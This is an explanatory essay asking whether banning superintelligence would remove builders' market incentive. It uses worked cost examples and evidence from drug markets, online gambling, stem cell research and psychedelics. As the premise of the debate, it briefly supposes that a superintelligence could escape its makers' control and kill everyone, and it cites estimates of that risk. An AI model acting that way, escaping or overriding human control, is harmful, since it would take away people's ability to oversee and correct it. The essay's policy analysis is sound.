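# Can a legal ban remove the market incentive to build a dangerous technology?

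## The argument that a ban leaves nobody with a reason to build

A ban is a law that forbids people to develop, make, sell or use something. Governments have banned alcohol, drugs, refrigerants and weapons, mostly after people had already begun to use them. Some scientists, politicians and campaigners now want to ban superintelligence, AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone builds it. They fear that its makers could not control it and that it might kill everyone.

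The market argument for a ban applies to products that don't exist yet. If a product is very expensive to develop and only paying customers could cover the expense, a law that removes those customers may also remove the reason to start, which would leave little for the police to enforce.

The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025 (Bloomberg, 2025, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once the public firmly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The signatories include people as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey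 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The statement covers development but doesn't mention sale or use, and it defines its target loosely. Its preamble describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's press release for the same institute uses "most". Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, thinks this looseness is a fatal flaw. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted, Ball argued that any legal definition would also cover systems worth having, such as a model that solves the open problems of mathematics and out-argues every lawyer without endangering anybody. The definition matters to the market argument because a wider one would remove more of the revenue builders could earn, but would also keep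 more useful products from everyone else.

### The terms, with a firework as the example

Suppose a firm wants to sell a new kind of firework rocket for garden parties (the figures are invented). Designing it, testing it and tooling the factory will cost £1 million. This is the *development cost*, F, which the firm must spend before it has anything to sell or use, however much it later sells. The firm expects to sell 400,000 boxes and make £5 on each after materials and wages, or £2 million in total. Subtracting F leaves an expected profit of £1 million, which is the firm's *market incentive*.

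Now parliament bans the making and selling of such rockets. Shops stop stocking them, but a few enthusiasts would still buy them on the *illegal market*, the trade that continues after a ban. Prices there are higher because sellers take risks. How many buyers the higher price puts off depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. Say the firm could sell 30,000 boxes this way and clear £12 on each, £360,000 in all. It also faces a one-in-five chance of a £500,000 fine, an *expected penalty* of £100,000. The remaining £260,000 is less than the £1 million development cost, so the firm drops the project without the police having to act.

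*Deterrence*, by contrast, occurs when an engineer turns down a well-paid job on the rocket because she is afraid of prison.

A rival that had finished an identical rocket the year before the ban would decide differently. It has already spent its million, so the £260,000 is all gain, and it may well carry on from the van. The argument therefore applies most strongly to technologies that nobody has developed yet. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, PauseAI, a volunteer campaign for halting the most powerful AI systems, counts it as a political advantage that it is not trying to regulate products people already enjoy. This is also an economic advantage.

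### The argument in numbered steps

Put as strongly as possible, the market argument for banning superintelligence runs:

1. Superintelligence is expensive to develop, and the builder must spend most of the money before there is anything to sell.
2. Expected lawful sales are what pay for that development.
3. A ban ends those sales and drives away the investors and staff without whom the project cannot go on.
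4. The illegal market that remains is too small to cover the development cost.
5. Therefore nobody builds.

In this form, the argument assumes only that a builder can work out whether a project would make money. It applies even if he doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous, doesn't respect the law, and doesn't expect to be caught. The argument is stronger for more expensive technologies, because each extra billion in development costs would have to come from illegal customers.

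A ban also addresses the problem that people are replaceable, which defeats most other ways of stopping a technology. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, points out that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut his laboratory down, Google would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips instead. Researchers are chasing "individual rewards of fame and fortune", and when one drops out, the reward is still there for the next. A law that removed the reward would affect all of them at once.

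Builders often defend their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Karpf's *The Myth of Technological Inevitability* quotes Richard Seed, who said of human cloning in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) that the chief executives of AI companies tell him much the same in private. Under the market argument, however, someone else will do it only if they can expect to be paid.

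### Who argues this way

Advocates rarely set these steps out in a row. The pieces turn up separately, in texts that mostly have other purposes.

The premise that sales pay for development is widely accepted. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* treats it as common knowledge that profit is the primary motivator of innovation in a free market. PauseAI's *FAQ* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) is not inevitable, because building it takes "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks" and an unrestricted supply of the most complex hardware in existence.

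PauseAI explains that it protests outside AI laboratories because a company's reputation affects its customers, investors, morale and recruitment. This is the closest support for the claim that a ban would drive away investors and staff, but it concerns protests. A criminal prohibition would presumably damage a company's reputation more than a protest does, though that inference still needs evidence. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, addresses staff more directly. It argues that a ban would slow AGI research even if people could physically evade it, because researchers generally want to think publishable thoughts and do work that their society regards as good or at least neutral, and an underground laboratory can offer neither.

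The fourth premise, about the size of the illegal market, gets the least support. Yudkowsky says a lawbreaker would have to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal datacenter, but the premise compares cost with income, and this gives only the cost. Even in secret, a machine that could do any mental work better than any person might earn its owner far more than a van full of fireworks would, so anyone who relies on this premise has to estimate how much.

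Tegmark's favourite precedent is human cloning. He thinks it could have made enormous sums, but stigma, and later bans, stopped it. If he is right about the sums, the prohibition overcame a market incentive without removing it. The law he proposed in the debate with Ball even depends on firms still having a market incentive. It would work something like drug approval, with a company first having to show independent experts that it can keep its system under control. He expects firms to race to meet the standard because the first to do so will make a lot of money.

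### Unprofitable, frightening, impossible

Advocates of a ban tend to conflate three claims: that it would make building unprofitable, frighten builders off, and make building physically impossible. Only the first concerns the market incentive.

The most quoted estimate of what a ban would achieve is mostly about deterrence. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms "would deter perhaps 99.9 percent ...". Police and intelligence agencies would handle the remaining 0.1 per cent, who would also lack anything like today's academic funding.

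The lost funding is at least loosely part of the market argument, and the rest is deterrence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no survey or precedent for the figure, and their "perhaps" marks it as a guess. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the danger depends on how many capable people carry on, and 0.1 per cent of every 10,000 people able to do such research is ten. They clearly expect some people to continue, since their proposal relies on intelligence agencies.

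However, their reason for wanting to ban publication does bear on the market argument's first premise, that development is expensive. The cost of an AI system depends heavily on its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and it rises as researchers find better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that a single paper in 2017 started the present wave of language models by describing an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AIs on specialised commercial chips. Enough further papers of that kind might make it possible to build powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Development would then no longer be expensive, and a builder would hardly need a market. A ban on research is meant to prevent this.

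The claim of physical impossibility concerns chips, because a developer without them cannot build the technology, however rich or willing to take risks. In another part of the supplement, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a cutting-edge AI today requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. PauseAI adds that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Yudkowsky wants states to gather all such chips into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision, and to be ready to destroy a rogue datacenter with conventional weapons as a last resort.

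Different people can get past each obstacle. A patron who wants no return on his money does not care that the project is unprofitable, and a fanatic may not care about prison. Neither can train a large model without hardware, but a smuggler might supply it. Fear of punishment and chip controls also strengthen the market argument, because they raise the builder's expected costs. The threat of punishment adds an expected penalty and makes staff more expensive, and scarce chips raise F.

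Advocates of a ban sometimes appeal to incentives unrelated to sales. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that a state which understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead, since its own people would die too. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, similarly argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This may be the better argument for governments, which don't depend on sales. But it can persuade only those who accept that the danger is real, whereas the market argument is supposed to persuade sceptics as well.

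### How complete a ban has to be

If the firework ban cuts sales from 400,000 boxes to 30,000, most people would call it a success. The harm falls roughly in proportion to sales, so 92 per cent fewer boxes means about 92 per cent fewer burnt hands. Yudkowsky gives the example of coal-fired power stations, where closing one makes the world a little less warm a century later. He denies that superintelligence works like this, because shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 per cent of the people. Tegmark puts the threshold at technologies for which "one mistake was one too many". Society could learn from car crashes and add seat belts, but nobody proposes learning about hydrogen bombs from accidents.

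This standard is much stricter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 groups would try to build a dangerous system, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of finishing. A ban that stops 180 of them cuts the number of attempts by 90 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the remaining 20 succeeds is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To bring that chance down to around 10 per cent, the ban must leave only two groups. So while a fireworks ban can succeed if hardly anybody builds, the market argument has to establish that nobody builds a dangerous system.

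The strict standard depends on how dangerous one believes the technology to be, and the two debaters disagree widely about that. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if companies are allowed to keep launching whatever they like. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. He would regulate AI largely as the United States has regulated computers and software, by learning from experience and making companies pay for the harm they cause. For someone who shares his view, a few illegal builders are an ordinary nuisance, and the main drawback of a ban is that it prevents good technology.

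Even on Tegmark's view, a ban that eventually fails may have been worth having. Yudkowsky's "slightly more time" describes a 5 per cent cut, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing the technology for potentially decades, which would leave a long time to learn how to control it.

### The questions the premises raise

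*Development is expensive.* How expensive is it, and how long will it stay expensive if methods keep improving? Could a group fund and carry out development in secret, without using chips and power stations that would reveal the project?

The argument depends on the premise that lawful sales pay for development. But if a company can lawfully sell a weaker system that shares most of its development with the forbidden one, the ban may remove only the market incentive for the last stage of the work. An army, a billionaire or a company that means to use the system itself might also pay for it without wanting any customers.

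According to this argument, a ban ends sales and drives away investors and staff. But investors might wait instead of leaving for good if the law names the conditions for its repeal. The work might also move underground or offshore, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns prohibited technologies tend to do. It is unclear how much punishment, for instance under the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would strengthen the ban's effect.

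*The illegal market is too small.* How large have illegal markets for other banned goods grown, and have they ever paid for developing something new, or only for making more of existing goods? Could the owner of a banned system sell its output to customers who don't know where it came from?

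## How expected sales pay for development

The firework firm dropped its rocket because £260,000 of illegal income would not cover the £1 million cost of development. The same comparison works for any technology, but it must also account for the risks that the project fails or that the police intervene before the income arrives.

### The builder's sum

F is still the development cost. Let V be the profit from lawful sales of the finished product, before subtracting F, and let q be the chance that the product works at all. A lawful firm builds if

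qV > F

Under a ban, let W be the profit from illegal sales, p the chance that the authorities catch the builder before he profits, and S the punishment expressed in money. He builds only if

(1 − p)qW − pS > F

He earns W only if he escapes and the product works, so W is multiplied by the probabilities of both. The expected penalty is pS. F appears by itself on the right because he spends it whether or not he is caught, although in practice an early arrest would save him part of it. This rule is a little harsher than the firework calculation, in which the firm paid its fine after selling the rockets and kept the takings. If the arrest had come before the sales, the illegal rockets would have been worth only 0.8 × £360,000 − £100,000, or £188,000.

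In a much bigger project, again with invented figures, a new machine costs $5 billion to develop and has an even chance of working. If it works, lawful sales would bring a profit of $40 billion and illegal sales $2 billion. The expected profit from lawful sales is therefore $20 billion, four times the development cost. Illegal sales have an expected profit of only $1 billion, so an illegal builder would expect to lose $4 billion even if p were zero and nobody enforced the law.

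The ban in this example cuts profit by more than it needs to. An illegal builder breaks even when W reaches F/q, which is $10 billion, so any ban that removes more than three quarters of the lawful profit is enough. The more lucrative a technology is relative to its cost, the more thorough a ban has to be. If the machine had been worth $400 billion, the same 95 per cent cut would have left $20 billion, and illegal building would have been profitable from the first day.

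### When development gets cheaper

Suppose next that better methods cut F to a third of its previous value every year, a rate chosen to make the effect easy to see. Everything else stays the same, including the lack of enforcement.

| Time since the ban | F | Expected illegal profit, qW | Does illegal building pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5 billion | $1 billion | No |
| One year | $1.67 billion | $1 billion | No |
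| Two years | $0.56 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

The ban stops working after about eighteen months, even though the illegal market has not grown. With p at zero, only the ratio of qW to F matters, so dividing F by nine helps the builder exactly as much as multiplying W by nine. An advocate of the ban therefore has to show that F will not fall too far, as well as that the illegal market will stay small.

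How long a ban keeps illegal building unprofitable also depends on how fast F falls. If F only halved every two years, building would stay unprofitable for more than four and a half years. That gives a government a reason to restrict research as well as sales, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Enforcement can also offset the fall for a while. After two years in the example, a 45 per cent chance of being caught would make building unprofitable again, even without a fine.

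As with the rival that had already finished its rocket, only the money still to be spent affects the decision. A firm that had spent $4.5 billion when the ban arrived would finish the machine, because the remaining $500 million would be less than the $1 billion it could expect to bring in.

Real projects often have a much smaller margin than this one. Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2022) estimated the value of drugs from how share prices moved when companies announced progress or failure. They estimated that the average drug from a small firm was worth $2.16 billion. At the preclinical stage, before any tests on people, the average net value of a drug was $50 million after allowing for risk and delay. A modest fall in expected sales could wipe out a margin of that size.

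The rule also assumes that somebody will fund any project with a positive expected return. The US Congressional Budget Office's model of drug development assumes the same, but slides from the think tank ITIF (2024) report interviews with investors whose decisions are more complicated. If investors turn down some of these projects, the rule will overstate how much people build, legally or illegally.

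### What drug companies do when markets change

The argument depends on builders responding to expected profit, which economists have tested mostly on medicines. The drug industry is a good test case because development is expensive and public records show what reaches the market. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because a good new drug creates its own sales, so drugs and sales would rise together even if companies ignored the market. A convincing study needs a market that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to the science.

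In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American baby boom to study how market size affects drug development. They sorted medicines into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They then held those spending habits fixed and let only the population and its income change. The potential market for drugs used mainly by the young shrank, while the market for drugs used in middle age grew. They compared these shifts with the drugs that US regulators approved between 1970 and 2000.

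A 1 per cent increase in a drug category's potential market was associated with about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs, and 3.5 per cent more drugs with an entirely new active ingredient. These estimates look too large, but Acemoglu and Linn note that actual use rose by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in potential market between 1980 and 2000, so innovation may have grown in proportion to actual sales. The result held in most of their checks, including controls for public research funding. It lost statistical significance when they removed antibiotics, and in one version that gave each major class of drugs its own time trend.

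The main estimates describe how companies divide research between categories, and the effect on total research can be very different. Without the adjustment for changes common to all categories in each period, the response fell from about 4 per cent to 0.22 per cent for new drugs and 0.41 per cent for new ingredients. Other things were changing over those decades, so the smaller figures don't isolate the effect on total research either. But they are consistent with companies moving their chemists from shrinking markets to growing ones. This helps the case for a ban, because researchers with other profitable work will leave a forbidden product sooner than researchers with none.

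Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied vaccines, a market in which government decisions drive demand. Three American policies had made vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases more profitable. A compensation fund introduced in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 federal health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for every infant, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. The policies aimed to get more people to take existing vaccines, and Finkelstein found no sign that new technology had prompted them.

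She compared the number of new clinical trials, which test a product on people, for the affected diseases with the number for 26 diseases that the policies didn't affect. Each affected disease gained about 1.2 trials a year on top of the initial 0.5 or so, an increase she describes as 2.5-fold. An extra dollar of expected yearly revenue brought about 6 cents of extra research spending a year. That is a small share, but a limited number of products were ready for trials, most trials don't lead to an approved vaccine, and a successful newcomer still has to share the market.

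The flu policy illustrates that V and W are expectations. Vaccination among older people probably rose little or no faster than it would have without the policy, but companies started more trials because they expected a bigger market. A ban also works through what builders believe about future sales, so it could fail if they overestimate the illegal market or expect an early repeal.

### Unfinished projects and early research

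Companies responded to the vaccine policies within about a year, far too quickly to have invented new vaccines. Finkelstein concludes that they already had feasible vaccines on the shelf, and people in the industry confirmed to her that companies routinely shelve projects after preclinical tests if they don't expect them to make money. This is good evidence for the market argument, because it shows that companies abandon technically promising work when it won't pay. But it also shows a weakness in the argument, because a shelved project keeps most of its value as knowledge, and its remaining F is much lower than the cost of starting afresh. Someone who later finds a buyer, or steals the files, can resume the project when it is nearly finished.

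At earlier stages, Finkelstein found no detectable increase in preclinical trials or patents. She warns that her data for those stages are poor. But *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) similarly found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D extended subsidised prescription drugs to many older and disabled Americans.

If early research responds so little to the market, a ban that covered only sales might not stop it, and F would go on falling. However, Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, studied a law that roughly doubled the period in which makers of certain antibiotics could sell without generic competition, and found more innovative activity at several stages of development. Losing nearly all customers might also do basic research great harm even if gaining extra customers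 does little for it, but none of these studies observed such a loss.

### How strong the response is

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) challenge the figure of 4 per cent most directly, in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*. They used drug sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted new chemical entities, which are medicines with a new active substance. Because innovation also affects sales, they isolated the effect of sales on innovation by using only the part of each market's size that could be predicted from population, deaths from disease and national income.

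"Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation" estimated the *elasticity of innovation*, the percentage by which new products increase when the expected market grows by 1 per cent. Its preferred estimate was 0.23, and its other specifications gave values from 0.03 to 0.32. The effect may be this small because a bigger market attracts more competitors, who push down prices, and because companies may already have made the easiest discoveries. Pfizer supported an institute to which two of the paper's four authors belonged, though a drug company arguing against price controls would presumably have preferred a higher number.

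The disagreement with Acemoglu and Linn shrinks when their elasticity is measured against actual sales instead of potential ones. It is then about 1, roughly four times the later estimate. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 10 per cent cut in expected revenue reduces innovation by 2.5 to 15 per cent, an elasticity between 0.25 and 1.5. That range includes Acemoglu and Linn's figure and begins just above the later one. According to the Schaeffer Center, which published the paper, the range comes from a critical review of past studies, so it summarises existing evidence and is not a new test.

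All these figures relate innovation to revenue, while the model uses profit. According to Healthcare Economist's *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), companies care about profit, but researchers can observe and predict revenue much more easily. Under a ban, revenue and profit can diverge because a smuggler's higher prices also have to cover higher costs.

Corzo Santamaria, Portela and Schwartz (2026), in *Valuation of Regulatory Risk on Pharmaceutical R&D*, calculate that losing two years of protection from competitors reduces a drug project's value about as much as a 30 per cent cut in its cash flow. They then predict that investment would fall by 10 to 25 per cent in the long run. This prediction uses a standard elasticity rather than a newly measured one, so it adds no evidence on how companies respond, but the valuation is relevant to W. An illegal seller can hardly ask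 a court to stop a rival from copying him, so he loses this protection altogether unless he can keep his methods secret.

### A market cut almost to nothing

Most of this evidence comes from moderate changes in markets that stayed lawful, such as when the population aged slowly or an insurer began to pay for more prescriptions. The change was much larger for hepatitis B vaccines. A recommendation to vaccinate infants added an estimated $518 million a year to the expected market, and infant vaccination rose from almost nothing to 90 per cent by 2000. But when a market disappears, the laboratories, staff and half-finished products are still there, so the response needn't be the reverse of what happens when a market appears.

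Estimates from the same body of research imply very different effects for a ban. In the example, the ban cuts profit from $40 billion to $2 billion, or 5 per cent of its original level. If the elasticity stayed constant over that whole range, the share of projects that survived would be 0.05 raised to the power of the elasticity. Half of the projects would survive with an elasticity of 0.23, one in twenty with an elasticity of 1, and about one in ninety with an elasticity of 1.5.

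The data are thinnest where a ban would operate. Acemoglu and Linn left out drugs for conditions affecting fewer than 200,000 people, partly because the law gives their makers special incentives. Dubois and colleagues dropped every class and period without a new drug because they had no sales from which to measure the market. Both teams also fitted curves that never reach zero while any market remains, so even with perfect data the curves could not show a point at which all development stops.

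Economic theory allows for a point at which research stops. In Acemoglu and Linn's theoretical model, a dollar of research buys a small chance, δ, of a discovery each year. The discovery earns a profit of π a year, which is worth π/r to a company that never loses its lead, where r is the interest rate. A company spends the dollar only if δπ/r is greater than 1, which is the condition qV > F with a cost of one dollar. Once π falls below r/δ, research on that drug stops completely. Acemoglu and Linn didn't test this prediction on markets small enough to reach the threshold, so it rests on their assumptions.

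Simple accounting supports the market argument better than any elasticity does. Dubois and colleagues cite development costs of $800 million to $1 billion per new drug, including the cost of failures, and assume that making, distributing and marketing the drug takes about half its revenue. A drug therefore needs lifetime sales of at least $1.6 billion to recover its development costs. Dubois and colleagues also estimate that it takes $2.5 billion in extra revenue to produce one more new drug. If a drug with lawful sales of that amount lost 95 per cent of them, it would bring in $125 million, or about $62 million after the other costs, far less than the $800 million needed to develop it. Only a drug with lawful sales above $32 billion would still be worth developing after such a cut. The advocates' arithmetic is therefore sound for ordinary products with high development costs.

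Diseases of the poor come closest to a natural test of how much development depends on expected sales, because the patients exist but can't pay. Acemoglu and Linn expect little research in such markets, and they cite the economist Michael Kremer, who argues that malaria is studied too little. But some research still happens, and in Finkelstein's data, new clinical trials of malaria vaccines rose from one every four years in the mid-1980s to one a year in the late 1990s. Companies ran more than 99 per cent of all the vaccine trials she counted, although governments or charities may have paid for some of them.

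An average also doesn't show which projects survive. If sales fall, companies will probably drop their least promising ideas first and keep the ones with the lowest costs or the richest customers. A ban could remove 95 projects out of 100 and leave the five most likely to succeed. If a technology is dangerous as soon as one copy exists, preventing it requires making the illegal profit too small to attract even the best-placed builder. An industry-wide elasticity can't show whether a ban does that.

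## How illegality drives away investors, staff and suppliers

A machine that costs a lawful firm $5 billion to develop would cost an illegal builder more, because he has to buy almost everything from people who would rather stay within the law. Some would charge extra, and others would refuse to deal with him at any price.

### What a forbidden project loses

Investors in a young company usually get their money back when it joins a stock exchange or a larger firm buys it. Neither is possible for an illegal company, so its investors have to wait for a share of the secret profits, and they can't sue the founder if he keeps those for himself.

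Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts for illegal work, so suppliers want cash in advance, and a builder who receives faulty machines usually can't sue. He can't rely on patents either, because patent applications are published and his would describe the illegal work. Banks close his accounts, which makes it hard to pay a thousand employees, and insurers won't cover a factory that the police may seize.

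Staff also have a lot to lose. An engineer who joins a banned project can't put it on her CV, may never be able to sell her shares in it, and risks a criminal record. A researcher who can't publish loses the usual way of getting the next job, and outsiders who would have spotted the project's mistakes never see the work.

All this raises the development cost, F, or lowers the chance of success, q. In the earlier example, F fell to $0.56 billion after two years, less than the $1 billion that an illegal builder could expect to earn. If illegality doubled every cost, F would be $1.11 billion and building would not yet pay. But when costs fall by two thirds a year, a single doubling delays the point at which building pays by only about seven and a half months. For a longer delay, the loss of staff and money would also have to slow the improvement in methods.

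### Why a bank may refuse before anyone is prosecuted

Suppose a bank earns £10,000 a year from a firework maker's account, and that keeping the account after the ban carries a 1 per cent chance of a £5 million fine. The expected penalty is £50,000, so the bank closes the account, even though it would probably never have been fined for keeping it. The same risk wouldn't stop the rival who has already finished his rocket and expects to make £260,000 from illegal sales.

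A ban can stop a project without a single prosecution. Even if the builder doesn't fear punishment, his bank does, and he can't run the project without it. The people whose help he needs mostly have other customers or other jobs, so a small risk is enough to make them leave.

However, refusals stop a builder only if every bank refuses him, or every supplier of something else he can't do without. That is more likely when there are few suppliers, as with the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, which only one company makes. Refusals have little effect on someone selling rockets for cash from a van, because he hardly needs banks or suppliers of this kind.

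### Online gambling

The US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 targeted banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Gambling* explains that the act blocked payments to illegal gambling businesses but didn't outlaw every form of internet gambling.

According to *Risky Business* (Laffey, 2008), the US Department of Justice believed that a 1961 law against betting by wire covered online gambling, so the big American casinos stayed out and start-ups in tax havens took the market. Between 2001 and 2006, 14 companies that ran or supported online gambling sites joined the London Stock Exchange. The largest, PartyGaming, was at one point worth more than British Airways, and its owners sold nearly £1.2 billion of shares within a year of its flotation. No American bank helped with any of these flotations.

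Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act on Saturday, 30 September 2006. PartyGaming announced before Monday that it would stop taking American players, though the president didn't sign the act until 13 October, according to Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets 105 Million on Return to U.S*. PartyGaming's shares lost 58 per cent in a day. Shares in 888 Holdings, which earned 52 per cent of its revenue from Americans, fell by more than 45 per cent, The Register (2006) reported. PartyGaming laid off hundreds of people, according to Card Player.

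Laffey puts the combined value of the 14 companies at £9.5 billion in June 2006 and about £3 billion a year later. The comparison is a little unfair, because seven of them had left the exchange or stopped trading by then, one after a takeover. But the other seven lost 63 per cent of their combined value.

Fear of prison probably contributed, even though nobody could have been prosecuted under an act that the president hadn't signed. That summer, the authorities arrested senior figures from two listed firms, BetOnSports and SportingBet, at American airports. Gambling and the Law's *A Surge in the War of Intimidation* describes alarm among everyone connected with the industry.

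Privately owned sites had no stock exchange listing to lose. In *The Real-World Impact Of The New Internet Gambling Act*, Rose (2006) reported "quiet whoops of joy" from many of their owners. American traffic to gambling sites fell 27 per cent in the first month, according to Laffey, but many customers soon moved to private firms such as PokerStars and Full Tilt. In *The Market for Online Poker*, Fiedler and Wilcke (2012) found that the United States was still by far the largest market for online poker in 2010, with 1.43 million active players and $973 million in net revenue.

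Americans' total spending on online gambling may hardly have fallen. American RadioWorks cites an estimate of $6 billion for 2005. Law360's *The Future Of US Internet Gambling Regulation* cites the casino lobby's estimate that offshore sites took $5.9 billion from Americans in 2008. Both figures are rough, and *Completely Made Up Numbers*, a critique of the lobby's more recent estimates, points out that offshore operators don't share their data.

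Laffey concludes that prohibition doesn't work. Sandberg's chapter on steering the order in which technologies arrive, *Differential Technology Development*, counts the act among the more successful attempts at control because it stopped a market aimed at Americans from growing. If the estimates are roughly right, both views are partly correct, because the market had been growing fast and then levelled off, but it didn't shrink much.

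The private sites still needed banks, and they used deception to get their services. One payment processor disguised poker transactions as purchases from clothing and jewellery shops, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Payment Processor for Online Poker Companies Pleads Guilty*. In April 2011 the department charged the founders of the three largest poker companies still serving Americans, froze more than 75 bank accounts and seized five internet addresses. The cases "appear to have dampened" American betting on commercial poker sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Remote Gaming and the Gambling Industry*. Threatening the banks had driven out the listed companies in days, but the government needed four and a half years and a criminal investigation to reach the biggest private ones.

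These sites needed little further development, and an owner who found the legal risk too great could sell to someone who minded it less. The poker player Daniel Negreanu sold his site to a firm in Curaçao in December 2005 after deciding that he couldn't run it while living in the United States, according to Network Computing's *Online Gambling Gone Wild*. Gambling is therefore good evidence that listed companies and their shareholders leave a business when it is banned, but weak evidence on whether anyone would pay to develop a banned product from scratch.

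### Embryonic stem cells

American policy on embryonic stem cells affected research at an early stage. These cells can develop into almost any tissue, but extracting them destroys a human embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for such research for the first time, but only on 21 existing cell lines (stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. The research remained legal, and scientists could still use private or state money to create and study new lines, but those who also took federal money for the approved lines had to keep two separate laboratories.

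In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect by counting how many later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, cited 16 early papers on embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that scientists also discovered in 1998 and that the policy didn't affect. If American scientists fell behind the rest of the world in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

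American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The gap was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer find a statistically significant difference between American and foreign output, though this does not show that American output had fully recovered.

The shortfall was smaller at richer universities, averaging about 33 per cent at the top 25 American universities and 46 per cent at other American institutions. The top group recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Some states also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

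The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the case that the federal limits increased total funding by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to fund research. That may be true, but Furman and colleagues found no sign that American scientists had gained an advantage by 2007.

The gap was already 51 per cent in 2001, although Bush didn't announce the policy until August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the coming rules may have discouraged scientists. The early gap fits the idea that people leave before anyone enforces a law, but it also makes the policy's own effect harder to measure.

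The recovery is a poor guide to what would happen under a ban. An illegal laboratory could not ask for donations openly or publish its findings, as Harvard and its scientists could. The sums were also small. The federal government spent about $24 million on this research in 2005, so a few generous donors could replace federal funding, whereas $50 million would cover only 1 per cent of a $5 billion project.

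### Psychedelic drugs

The 1971 United Nations Convention on Psychotropic Substances requires states to prohibit LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) and similar drugs, except for authorised scientific work and very limited medical purposes. Despite this exception, research nearly disappeared. Doctors published more than 1,000 clinical papers on LSD between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, covering some 40,000 patients, but almost none for decades after governments banned it.

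Researchers were allowed in principle to study banned drugs such as psilocybin, but they couldn't get what they needed. In 2013 a British hospital had to spend about a year and many thousands of pounds to get a licence for these drugs, and only three of several thousand hospitals had one. Few manufacturers had a licence either, and one British scientist was quoted at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin. Most grant-giving bodies avoided funding the research. In one American trial, two people had to weigh a few milligrams of psilocybin every day to prove that nobody had stolen any.

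David Nutt, a neuroscientist at Imperial College London, has campaigned against these rules for years. In *Illegal drugs laws*, he calls the drug conventions' effect "perhaps the greatest restrictions of medical and life sciences research". He and his colleagues want governments to exempt research from the strictest controls, and two British scientific societies have endorsed the call, according to Imperial College London's *Drug laws censor science researchers*.

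Sandberg notes that illegal drugs are still widely produced and used after decades of global enforcement, while research on them has fallen drastically. The rules most restricted the people who obeyed them, since dealers operated without licences.

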